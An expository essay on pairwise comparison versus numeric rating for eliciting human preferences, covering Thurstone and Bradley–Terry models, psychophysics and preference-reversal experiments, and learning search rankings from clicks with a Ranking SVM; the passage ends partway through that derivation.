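# Pairwise comparison and numeric rating as ways of eliciting human preferences, from search ranking to robotics

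## Two ways of asking what someone prefers

Pairwise comparison and numeric rating are two ways of finding out what people want. Suppose a passenger watches recordings of two short drives by the same self-driving car. In drive A, the car waits for a gap before it changes lanes. In drive B, it squeezes in ahead of a van. With pairwise comparison, the passenger says which of the two drives was better, but not by how much. With numeric rating, the passenger gives each drive its own score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10.

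Comparisons give ordinal data, which records only the order of the options. People who collect ratings usually treat them as cardinal data, in which the size of the differences also matters, so the step from 4 to 6 is twice the step from 6 to 7. But the gaps between a passenger's ratings may not match the differences in how strongly the passenger prefers each option.

With either method, the engineer wants to estimate the passenger's utility for each drive, meaning the unobserved value the passenger is assumed to place on it. Knowing only that the passenger preferred drive A to drive B is of little use, because the car will meet roads that neither recording showed. The car needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action or course of behaviour, and a learning system then tries to maximize that number. The engineer therefore has to turn answers about a few drives into numbers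 and extend those numbers to drives nobody has watched. Any distortion in the answers carries over into the reward function.

### What a score depends on

Two raters may both prefer drive A to drive B but use the scale differently. The harsh one would give A a 6 and B a 4, while the lenient one would give them a 9 and a 7. If each rater scores both drives, A averages 7.5 and B averages 5.5, which matches their preference. But raters often see only some of the items. If the harsh rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B gets the higher score, 7 to 6, even though both raters prefer A.

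Adding raters helps only if chance spreads the harsh and lenient ones evenly over the drives. Suppose nine harsh raters and one lenient rater score drive A, while one harsh rater and nine lenient raters score drive B. A averages 6.3 and B averages 6.7, even though all twenty raters would agree that A is better.

The obvious way to correct for differences in raters' harshness is to subtract each rater's usual score. This requires several scores from every rater, and it works only if a rater's harshness shifts all their scores by the same amount. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe how the shift could vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, one reviewer's 0.2 may match another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 matches the other's 0.9. They also quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores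 and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain useful information beyond each rater's ordering of items, although many researchers have concluded that only the ordering is worth keeping. In their method, a coin toss decides which rater gets which item, and a rule then picks the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. One version picks the higher-scored item three times in four when the gap is one point, and eleven times in twelve when it is five. In the example of the two drives, if the harsh rater gets A, then A scores 6 and B scores 7, and the rule correctly picks A a quarter of the time. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 9 and 4, and the rule picks A eleven times in twelve. Over both assignments it is right 58% of the time, whereas always picking the higher score is right half the time,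 no better than guessing. The rule does better because the gap is wider when the lenient rater gets the better drive.

The advantage is small, and it depends on each rater's scores matching that rater's own order of preference, which Wang and Shah concede may not happen in quick crowdsourced work. A single comparison from either rater would have settled the matter, but that rater would have had to watch both drives.

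### From answers to a scale

Because one person judges both drives in a comparison, that person's harshness doesn't affect which drive wins. It is not obvious how to derive a utility from the resulting wins and losses, but it is possible because people contradict themselves.

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed that a specimen of handwriting, say, does not make the same impression on a person every time. The impression fluctuates around a most common value, and the person reports whichever of two specimens seems better at that moment. In present-day terms each impression is a utility plus Gaussian noise, random error that follows the bell curve. In the simplest version of his law, which he numbered Case V, every option has the same spread of noise, σ, and the noise on one option is independent of the noise on the other. Then

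P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2)),

where u_A and u_B are the two utilities and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because two noisy impressions enter every judgment. Equal utilities give 50%. The further apart the utilities are, the rarer the upsets, and an observer who counts the upsets can work back to the distance.

Thurstone's full law gave each option its own spread and allowed the noise on the two options to be correlated. This version is more realistic but needs much more data. He counted 2n − 1 unknowns for n options and one equation per pair, so solving the system requires at least five options. In later work, "the Thurstone model" usually refers to the simple version.

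Thurstone soon applied the method to the seriousness of crimes, which no instrument can measure. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students a list of 19 offences arranged in every possible pair and had them underline the more serious offence in each, guessing if they had to. About 75% thought forgery worse than bootlegging. He used these percentages to infer distances on a scale. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart than B and C. From the finished scale, he calculated that 83% of the students should judge seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had done so. For other pairs, the calculated figure was off by 6 to 9 percentage points. The scale was built from the same answers, so these calculations were not forecasts, but 171 separate proportions could easily have fit worse with 19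 positions on a line and a spread for each.

For one pair of offences, the scale reversed the majority's direct judgment. 56% of the students rated homicide worse than rape, but rape ended up higher on the scale because of how each compared with the other 17 offences. Thurstone acknowledged that this might only reflect unreliable data. But it does show that a scale of this kind summarises all the comparisons, so its order can differ from the result of any one of them.

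Engineers today mostly use a near twin of his formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

A utility difference of 0 again gives 50%; a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for ranking chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They gave each option a positive "worth" π, so that A's chance of winning is π_A / (π_A + π_B); taking u as the logarithm of π gives the formula above. The model differs from Thurstone's only in the shape of the curve, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026)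 lists the alignment of AI systems with human preferences among the model's current uses.

Suppose passengers compare the two drives ten times and A wins seven. The difference in utility that makes this result most probable is the logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. By the usual approximation, a 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so ten answers are too few to tell whether A is better.

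If B beats another drive, C, six times out of ten, the difference between their scores is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. With C set at zero, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.25. Nobody has compared A with C, but under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain. The odds of A beating C are therefore 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5, so A should win about 78% of the time.

Then someone runs the missing comparison, and A beats C only six times in ten. No three utilities fit all three results exactly. The best fit puts A at 0.69, B at 0.14 and C at zero, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.85 to 0.55 although not one passenger has changed an answer about A and B. To find such a fit, an analyst starts with equal worths and repeatedly replaces each one by

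π_i = w_i / Σ_j (n_ij / (π_i + π_j)),

where w_i is the number of times option i has won, n_ij is the number of times people have compared i with j, and the sum runs over the other options. After each round the analyst rescales the worths so that they add up to one. Only the total wins of each option and the number of comparisons per pair enter the calculation. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, found that about ten rounds usually give four correct decimals.

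He analyzed a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgments in all. Nobody had tasted the third version against the fourth. Their fitted worths were 0.23 and 0.14, so the model predicts that the third would win about 62% of tastings against the fourth. A statistical test on the pairs that people tasted gave no reason to doubt the model, but it could not check that prediction.

Pairwise comparisons put items on a single scale, however, only if a chain of comparisons links them all. If one group of passengers compares only motorway drives and another compares only city drives, their answers yield two scales that can't be joined. Cattelan (2012) makes the same point in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* with two studies of beverages, whose results can be combined only if at least one drink appears in both. If people had instead rated each drink on a common scale of liking, an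 analyst might have been able to pool the two studies directly.

### What the scale leaves out

Adding 5 to every utility changes none of the predicted choices, so the zero point is arbitrary and no number of comparisons will reveal a true one. Thurstone set his at vagrancy, the offence his students thought least serious. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers when one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. This is a serious problem for the car, because the better of two drives may still be so bad that the passenger would rather walk. If the passenger had rated the drives 2 and 3, we could at least suspect this. Finding a true zero takes a further experiment, and Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* mentions one that his laboratory carried out for a scale of utility.

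The unit of the scale is also odd, because it comes entirely from inconsistency in people's answers. If A beats B ten times out of ten, the best estimate of the gap between them is infinite. Cattelan notes the same problem with a player who wins every match, and describes corrections that keep the estimate finite. If two drives are identical except for one faint jolt, and every passenger picks the smoother one, the model reports an enormous difference in utility, even though no passenger would pay anything to avoid the jolt. If two drives differ in a serious way that is hard to see, passengers might split evenly, and the model would rate the drives as equal. The models do produce cardinal numbers from ordinal answers, but those numbers measure how reliably people tell the options apart, which matches how much they care only if the noise is about the same for every pair.

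Both models also assume that all judges share a single utility for each option. Bradley describes a small tasting of roast pork from pigs on three diets, in which two judges each compared every pair five times. Meat from diet 1 won only one of its ten comparisons with the first judge, but won seven of ten with the second and came first. The pooled wins for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which looks like near indifference with diet 2 slightly ahead, and describes neither judge. Thurstone similarly worried that one bell curve would hardly describe a whole group's taste for artichokes or oysters. Fitting a separate scale to each person avoids this problem but requires far more answers per person.

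The simple formula also assumes that the errors in judging two specimens are independent, and Thurstone saw two ways in which this could fail. First, a judge in a generous mood finds more merit in both specimens, so the errors rise together. They cancel in the comparison, which is an advantage of comparing, but the formula then overstates the distance between the specimens. Second, a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, an effect Thurstone knew from judgments of lifted weights and shades of grey. He expected this effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting. If it is not, an option has no fixed utility to find, because its value depends on what it is compared with. Cattelan warns that repeated answers from one person are also unlikely to be independent, so ten answers from one passenger may provide less information than ten independent answers.

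### What comparing costs

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n options, so ten recorded drives make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A passenger can rate ten drives after watching each recording once, but comparing every pair takes ninety viewings, unless the passenger remembers some drives well enough to compare them without rewatching.

An experimenter doesn't have to ask about every pair. Nine comparisons can link ten drives in a chain, though an error in any link then shifts every drive beyond it. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) worked out how the accuracy of the scale depends on which pairs people compare, which gives an experimenter with a fixed budget some guidance on what to ask.

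Each choice between two options also provides little information, at most one bit (the amount in a fair coin toss), while a rating on a ten-point scale could provide up to 3.3 bits. If the engineer can already predict the choice with 95% confidence, it provides less than a third of a bit on average. Pairs of closely matched options are the most informative, but they are also likely to be the hardest for passengers to judge.

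Reviewers for the 2016 machine learning conference NIPS scored each paper from 1 to 5 on four features. According to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), such ratings make reviewers read each paper more carefully, while rankings avoid ties and differences in calibration between reviewers.

Ratings contain more information than comparisons, because a 6 and a 7 can be turned into an order but can't be recovered from one. But people may not compare two things by first scoring each in their heads, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* In their crowdsourcing tasks, direct comparisons were faster and usually less error-prone than scores. The paper also shows that, up to constant factors, the error of both methods falls at the same rate as answers accumulate, so the choice between them depends on how noisy people's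 individual answers are.

### The claim that comparing is easier

Writers on the subject often say that comparing is easier, but don't always say what it is easier than. Cattelan means that it is easier than putting a whole list in order. Bradley, who came to the subject through taste and smell, means that judging is easier with few samples at a time, before the senses tire. Neither claims that comparing is easier than scoring one item by itself. Shah and colleagues do, but Wang and Shah expect this advantage to disappear when people must spend real time and effort on each item, as in peer review.

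"Easier" also covers several claims, and some can be true when others are false. If it means faster, the answer can be timed, as long as the timing includes deciding where a drive belongs on the scale and not just clicking. If it means more consistent, the test is whether a passenger gives the same answer next week, or whether two passengers agree, though people can be consistent about a faint jolt that hardly matters to them. If it means less tiring, an experiment with ten questions is too short, because the effect has to be measured around the hundredth answer. The hardest claim to test is that comparisons come closer to what people want. Speed and consistency are not evidence for that. Testing it requires building one car from the comparisons and another from the scores, putting the passenger in both, and finding out which ride the passenger would rather take again.

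## Laboratory evidence on judging one thing and judging two

Absolute identification is a standard psychology task for measuring how well people judge one thing at a time. A person hears a single tone from a numbered set, such as ten tones of rising pitch, and has to give its number. The experimenter usually reveals the right answer before playing the next tone. The task also works with the length of lines or the saltiness of water. It resembles scoring a drive from 1 to 10, except that every tone has a correct number, so the experimenter can count the mistakes.

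### How many levels people can name

People often make mistakes when they have to identify single stimuli drawn from a set of more than a few. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed the early results, including an experiment with tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits about which one had sounded, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. The equivalent was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness. Observers did best with the position of a pointer between two marks, where they could identify ten to fifteen positions. The average across the results Miller listed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

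Spreading the tones further apart barely helps, even when the range of frequencies changes by a factor of about 20. Listeners who can name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another can't name all ten when they form a single series. A finer scale doesn't help either. Observers who could report the pointer's position with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed no more information than observers who chose only from the positions in use. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer categories add little, and the hunch was sound at least for pitch.

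*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) cites an estimate that people's numerical judgments of a magnitude vary about a hundred times as much as their discriminations between two magnitudes. In the paper's own experiment, 120 students named tones from sets of six, eight or ten, with neighbouring tones 6% or 12% apart in frequency. With ten tones, their answers conveyed only 1.3 to 1.4 bits of information, not enough to name even three tones reliably. Yet the same students mistook whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before in only 1.2% of their answers.

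In *Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture for robotics students, Bıyık makes the same point with colours. It is hard to say how dark a blue is, but easy to say which of two blues is darker. By Miller's figures, a person can name about five levels of brightness, so two blues that look plainly different side by side may well get the same score.

A comparison still conveys less information than a score, at most one bit against about 2.5 bits for naming a tone, but it can reveal smaller differences. If a passenger scoring a hundred drives can distinguish only six or seven levels of quality, each level will hold about fifteen drives, and one round of scores won't reliably order the drives within a level.

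Drives also differ in many ways, whereas the tones differed in only one. Miller pointed out that people can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words. In one experiment, listeners rated each tone separately on six properties, including pitch, loudness and duration, and conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 kinds of tone. A passenger who scored a drive separately for smoothness and for the gaps it leaves might similarly convey more than one overall score does. But an overall score combines those properties into one number. The experiments in Miller's review concerned sensations, not liking, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the limit for liking is also about six levels. Miller's first suggestion for getting around the limit was to make relative judgments instead of absolute ones.

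### Judging each item against the last

It is odd that people tell two tones apart so easily and name them so badly. Most theories assume that a listener compares each tone with remembered magnitudes, such as a boundary between "number 4" and "number 5". Stewart and colleagues proposed that listeners make no use of such memories. In their relative judgment model, the listener hears how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that step to the last correct number. Leaving out a constant that converts steps in pitch into steps on the answer scale,

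answer = last correct number + (current step + a₁ × previous step + a₂ × the step before that + …) + noise.

The extra terms are there because the listener's impression of the current step mixes with traces of earlier ones. Suppose the last three tones were numbers 9, 3 and 5, and the listener has just learned that the second was a 3. The current step is +2 and the previous one was −6. If a tenth of the previous step is added to the current one, the listener hears a step of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and answers about 4.4 instead of 5. The answer shifts towards the tone just before and away from the tone before that. Listeners' errors show this pattern, which had been hard to explain with theories of stored magnitudes.

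The noise in the model grows with the number of possible answers. If the last tone was number 4 of ten and the new one is higher, the listener has six numbers to choose from. If the last tone was number 6 instead, the listener has only four, so mistakes are less likely. On average, tones in the middle of the range leave more possible answers than tones at the ends, and people do name the middle ones less accurately.

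The 2005 paper describes an experiment by Stewart and Chater that tested whether the previous item helps people or merely biases them. Listeners identified eight levels of loudness, and each sound was randomly either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and accuracy fell. Accuracy should have improved if the previous sound merely biased an absolute judgment. The fall is what one would expect if people need the previous sound as a reference and find a hiss hard to compare with a tone.

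Stewart and colleagues then gave false feedback to 19 students who were naming ten tones. On 5% of trials, the "correct" answer the students saw was one number off. Their next answer shifted in the same direction by an average of 0.57, while the model predicts a shift of one. The shift also appeared when the false feedback confirmed a student's wrong answer. This is evidence against the explanation that students readjust a stored scale after an apparent mistake, because a student who is told they were right has no reason to readjust. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the shift was less than one because people also keep some memory of earlier tones.

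A passenger who scores drives gets no feedback, because a drive has no correct score. According to the model, people without feedback treat their own last answer as correct, so an error in one score carries over to the next. Stewart and colleagues simulated 100,000 judgments of ten tones, alternating between runs with and without feedback. Without feedback, the information an answer conveyed about its tone fell from 1.23 to 0.73 bits, while the influence of the previous answer rose from 0.05 to 0.82 bits. Experiments with people confirm that the previous answer matters more without feedback. The drop in information comes only from the simulation and depends on a model that other psychologists dispute.

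The main rival to the relative judgment model is SAMBA, according to which people keep a lasting memory of the two ends of the range and place each item between them. Guest, Adelman and Kent write in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* that SAMBA explains more of the known results than any other model, including response times, which the relative judgment model leaves out. SAMBA can also explain the effect of false feedback, if feedback helps people remember the ends of the range. But to match people's high accuracy when the same item appears twice in a row, its designers had to assume that people replace one of the ends with the previous item on 62.5% of trials, so SAMBA also involves a good deal of relative judgment.

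Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that accuracy rises after a large jump between items, and that the relative judgment model could reproduce this only by fitting other results worse. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the rise when fitted to the raw answers, but underestimates it. Unevenly spaced items are a more serious problem for the model. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that people then need lasting knowledge of how the set is laid out, but argue that this can be knowledge of the differences between items, which brings them close to their critics' position.

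To test relative judgment directly, Guest and colleagues showed 16 students one line at a time from a set of eight lengths and asked how many sizes separated it from the line before. Even when the two lines were identical, the students got only 35% right. For large differences, they did no better than the 12.5% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that people are unlikely to identify lines by comparing each with the one before, since they are so bad at it. They concede that the process might be unconscious and that their task gave a different kind of feedback.

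The students had to say how large the difference was, whereas a passenger making a pairwise comparison of two drives only has to give its direction, which Stewart's listeners almost always got right. The result therefore matters more for anyone who wants to ask "how much better?". It also shows how quickly people can forget something they have just seen. This is relevant to pairwise comparison too, because a passenger who watches two recordings in turn has to compare the second with a memory of the first.

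On one theory, an item's score also depends on the previous item, and on the other, it also depends on what the rater takes to be the best and worst of the set. An engineer can reduce the first problem by shuffling the order of drives for each passenger, and the second by showing every passenger the same extreme examples before they start.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Experiments on gambling suggest that people can rank bets one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they give each a number. Comparing and scoring may therefore differ in what they measure, as well as in how precisely they measure it.

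Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots. In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

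The students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they later put a higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, happened in only 6% of cases. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". Their ratings averaged about 3 whether or not they later reversed themselves, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

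Two more experiments varied the price and the stakes. The percentages below follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| People | Price they named | Stakes | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real money | 56% | 11% |

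Buying prices reduced the effect because people overpriced the long shots less. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. In the third and most careful experiment, each student went through the choices and the prices three times, heard their earlier answers before giving a final one, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. The wheel also set the offer for each ticket, so students did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to them.

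Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals, using a model that, like Thurstone's, treats inconsistent answers as noise. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, the same in both tasks, and sometimes slips in choosing or in pricing. They could then calculate p(1 − p) from the proportions of the four possible outcomes. This value can never exceed 0.25, but in every experiment it came out at about 0.27 or more, so no rate of random slips fits the data.

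The experimenters also tried to talk 11 of the 14 students in the third experiment out of their reversals. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. The experimenters then described a "money pump" to the other five. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The student has lost $3, holds no bet, and by the same answers should agree to repeat the trades. Three of the five then changed their answers. The other two still refused, insisting that their answers showed how they felt.

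The result conflicts with economists' assumption that people have one set of preferences, however you ask about them. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They controlled for possible flaws in the earlier designs, for instance by letting people say they didn't care which bet they played, but the reversals remained. When people chose the safe bet, they reversed their preference 56% of the time without real incentives and 70% of the time with them. Later work has questioned whether that increase is real, because it depends on how reversals are counted. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect outside universities, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

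Collins and James (2015) note, however, that Cox and Grether reduced preference reversals in 1996. In some experiments where people repeat the task and get feedback, the remaining reversals go equally often in both directions, as ordinary mistakes would.

### Why the price and the choice disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downwards too little for everything else. A safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, so its price comes out about right, while a long shot needs a lot and ends up overpriced. A choice between bets has no such starting point. In their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the amount to win affected the prices but not the choices, and the amount to lose affected the choices but not the prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes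 of preference reversal*, use the term scale compatibility for the general principle that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer.

This explanation makes it harder to use the gambling experiments as evidence against numeric rating, because a score from 1 to 10 is not in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in 1968 that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do, while prices do not. The experiments show that a number can misrepresent a preference when its unit matches one feature of the option. If an engineer asked passengers how many minutes of delay a smoother ride was worth, they might well give too much weight to journey time. A plain score has no such unit, so it may escape this particular distortion.

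The experiments also changed two things at once. When the students chose, they gave a different kind of answer and saw two bets instead of one. One student said that the value of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". To test whether having a comparison matters by itself, an experimenter has to keep the kind of answer the same and change only how many options people see.

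In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was as good as new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, averaging $24 compared with $20 for the torn one.

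Scale compatibility can't explain this, because everyone answered in dollars. Hsee proposes that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000. A passenger who watches one recorded drive may not know whether a two-second gap to the car ahead is generous, but can tell that it is shorter than the gap in another recording.

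Hsee's participants gave a number in both conditions, so seeing both dictionaries was enough for the larger one to get the higher number, without participants having to choose between them. An engineer could therefore show a passenger two drives and ask for a score for each. The scores would then reflect attributes that are hard to judge from one drive alone, though the passenger would have to watch as many recordings as for a comparison.

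### Which answer to trust

The better format depends on whether the attribute that stands out in a comparison will still matter once the other option is gone. The number of entries matters to anyone who uses a dictionary, and people neglected it in separate judgments only because they couldn't interpret it, so the side-by-side judgment was closer to what they wanted. But most people live with one option at a time. A passenger who compares recordings of two car rides may prefer the one without a faint jolt, yet never notice the jolt when riding in the car. In that case, the separate score better predicts how the passenger will feel.

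Tversky and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between prices and choices for bets to the prices, especially the overpricing of long shots. They counted a bet as overpriced if someone priced it above a sum of money but chose that sum over the bet. This test locates the disagreement precisely, but it uses a choice as the standard for judging a price. Someone who trusted prices more could describe the same answers as faulty choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic were more even-handed and warned against inferring utilities from either prices or choices.

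Pairwise choices can contradict one another, as Amos Tversky showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble offered 25 cents less than the one before but one more chance in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. When choosing between neighbours, people tended to take the larger prize. When choosing between the first and the last, they could easily see the difference in chances and tended to take the safer gamble. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, but preferred the last to the first.

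The evidence for intransitive choices is well known but limited. Tversky selected 8 of 18 students who had shown some tendency to choose intransitively in a first session, and found the pattern in six of them. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that only one student's choices departed from a consistent order by more than chance could explain. Tversky and colleagues later found that intransitive choices could not adequately explain the reversals between choices and prices.

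Still, a cycle would make a scale built from comparisons misleading. Suppose a passenger prefers drive A to B, B to C and C to A, each nine times in ten. If each pair is compared ten times, every drive wins ten of its twenty comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same utility. The engineer would conclude that the passenger was indifferent, even though the passenger had a clear preference within each pair. Separate scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but they would hide this passenger's conflicting choices just as completely.

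Tversky did not think such people were irrational. Lichtenstein and Slovic report his argument that the effort a shortcut saves can outweigh the harm from its mistakes, as long as nobody arranges the options to exploit it. An engineer might do so by accident when choosing closely matched pairs because they are informative, since people are most likely to ignore a small difference in such pairs. A car trained only on these pairs could learn that a slightly shorter gap doesn't matter to passengers, and then treat a much shorter gap the same way.

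## Learning a search ranking from clicks

Participants in the laboratory experiments knew that someone wanted their judgment, whereas people using a search engine are only looking for something. Their clicks still provide evidence of what they want. Researchers call this implicit feedback because it comes from ordinary behaviour instead of an explicit answer. It costs almost nothing to collect, and users don't have to fill in a form.

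An engineer can treat a click as a crude rating, scoring clicked links 1 and unclicked links 0, or as a comparison between the clicked link and the links the person passed over. Thorsten Joachims argued for treating clicks as comparisons in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) and tested the idea on a search engine he had built.

### Why a click is not a score

Joachims took his evidence against the crude rating from LASER, an earlier search engine for about 30,000 web pages at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines* (Boyan, Freitag and Joachims, 1996) describes how LASER picked one of three ranking methods at random for each search. The simplest counted how many of the search words appeared on a page. Another gave more weight to words that were frequent on the page but rare elsewhere. The third also took account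 of titles, headlines and links, with settings the designers had tuned by hand.

The designers thought the three methods differed clearly in quality. If people clicked on good pages wherever they appeared, a better ranking should have its clicks nearer the top. But the average position of the clicked links was nearly the same for all three methods, at 6.26 for the word count, 6.18 for the weighted words and 6.04 for the hand-tuned method. Joachims attributes this to people looking at only the first ten or so links and clicking on the most promising of those, however good or bad they are, so they may miss a much better page further down.

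These averages are less conclusive than the 2002 paper suggests. It gives the number of searches as about 1,400, but in the original report that is the total for all three methods. People clicked on something in only about half of those searches, which leaves roughly 230 searches with clicks per method. The margin of error is therefore about one position either way, large enough to hide a modest difference. Two months later, with more data, the averages were 6.33 for the word count and 5.33 for the hand-tuned method, though the margins of error still overlapped.

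The same clicks did separate the three methods when Boyan and colleagues looked up where each of the other methods would have placed the clicked pages.

| Method that produced the list people saw | Average position by word count | Average position by weighted words | Average position by hand-tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.3 | 46.9 | 28.9 |
| Weighted words | 54.0 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
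| Hand-tuned | 48.5 | 24.6 | 6.0 |
| Average of the three | 36.3 | 25.9 | 16.2 |

People click near the top of whatever list they see, so each method ranked the clicked pages higher than the other methods did when it had produced the list. Averaging each column gives every method this advantage equally often, and the averages put the methods in the order the designers expected. The clicks therefore did contain information about quality, but the designers could see it only by comparing how different methods ranked the same pages.

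### From clicks to comparisons

In Joachims's main example, someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on the links at positions 1, 3 and 7. If this person read the list from the top, they saw link 2 before clicking on link 3, and decided against it. By the same reasoning, they passed over links 2, 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on link 7. The clicks therefore yield five preferences:

- link 3 over link 2
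- link 7 over link 2
- link 7 over link 4
- link 7 over link 5
- link 7 over link 6

The general rule is that a clicked link is preferred to every unclicked link above it. The click on link 1 produces no comparisons, since no link is above it. The rule doesn't order the three clicked links among themselves or use links 8 to 10, which the person may never have seen.

Every preference the rule can produce, including these five, contradicts the order in which the links appeared. If someone clicks only on the top link because it is what they wanted, the rule produces no preferences. A program could also satisfy every preference from every search by reversing each list. To prevent this, Joachims added 50 artificial preferences for each clicked page over pages picked at random from the other candidates. He expected most of them to be true, and they kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original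 ones.

### The Ranking SVM

The preferences concern particular pages in particular searches, but a search engine must also rank pages for searches nobody has made before. Joachims solved this with the Ranking SVM, a variant of the support vector machine, which is a standard method for sorting examples into two classes.

It starts by describing each page with features, meaning measurable properties such as how well the page's title matches the search words. The page's score is a weighted sum of its features:

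score = w · φ(q, d),

where φ(q, d) is the list of features of page d for search q, and w is the list of weights. The search engine sorts pages by score, so the task is to find good weights.

Each preference limits what the weights can be. Suppose there are only two features: the title match, from 0 to 1, and whether Google places the page in its top ten, which is 1 or 0. Link 3 has the values 0.8 and 0, and link 2 has 0.3 and 1. Link 3 gets the higher score if

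0.8w₁ > 0.3w₁ + w₂, or 0.5w₁ − w₂ > 0.

So the preference for link 3 requires the weight on the title match to be more than twice the weight on Google's top ten.

Joachims wanted weights that put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. He measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five pages make ten pairs, so a ranking with three pairs in the wrong order has a tau of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Clicks are noisy, and usually no weights satisfy every preference. Finding the weights that violate the fewest preferences is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

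The Ranking SVM therefore allows violations but charges for them. Each preference gets a slack variable ξ, which can't be negative, and the constraint for a preference for page i over page j becomes

w · φ(q, dᵢ) ≥ w · φ(q, dⱼ) + 1 − ξ.

If the preferred page leads by 1 or more, the slack is zero. If it leads by only 0.4, the slack is 0.6, and if it trails by 2, the slack is 3. The program then looks for the weights that minimize

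½ w · w + C Σ ξ,

where the sum runs over all preferences. The first term keeps the weights small, so that a few odd clicks can't produce extreme ones, and the constant C determines how much violations cost in comparison. This problem has no false minima in which a program could get stuck.

Moving both pages to the same side of the constraint gives

w · (φ(q, dᵢ) − φ(q, dⱼ)) ≥ 1 − ξ.

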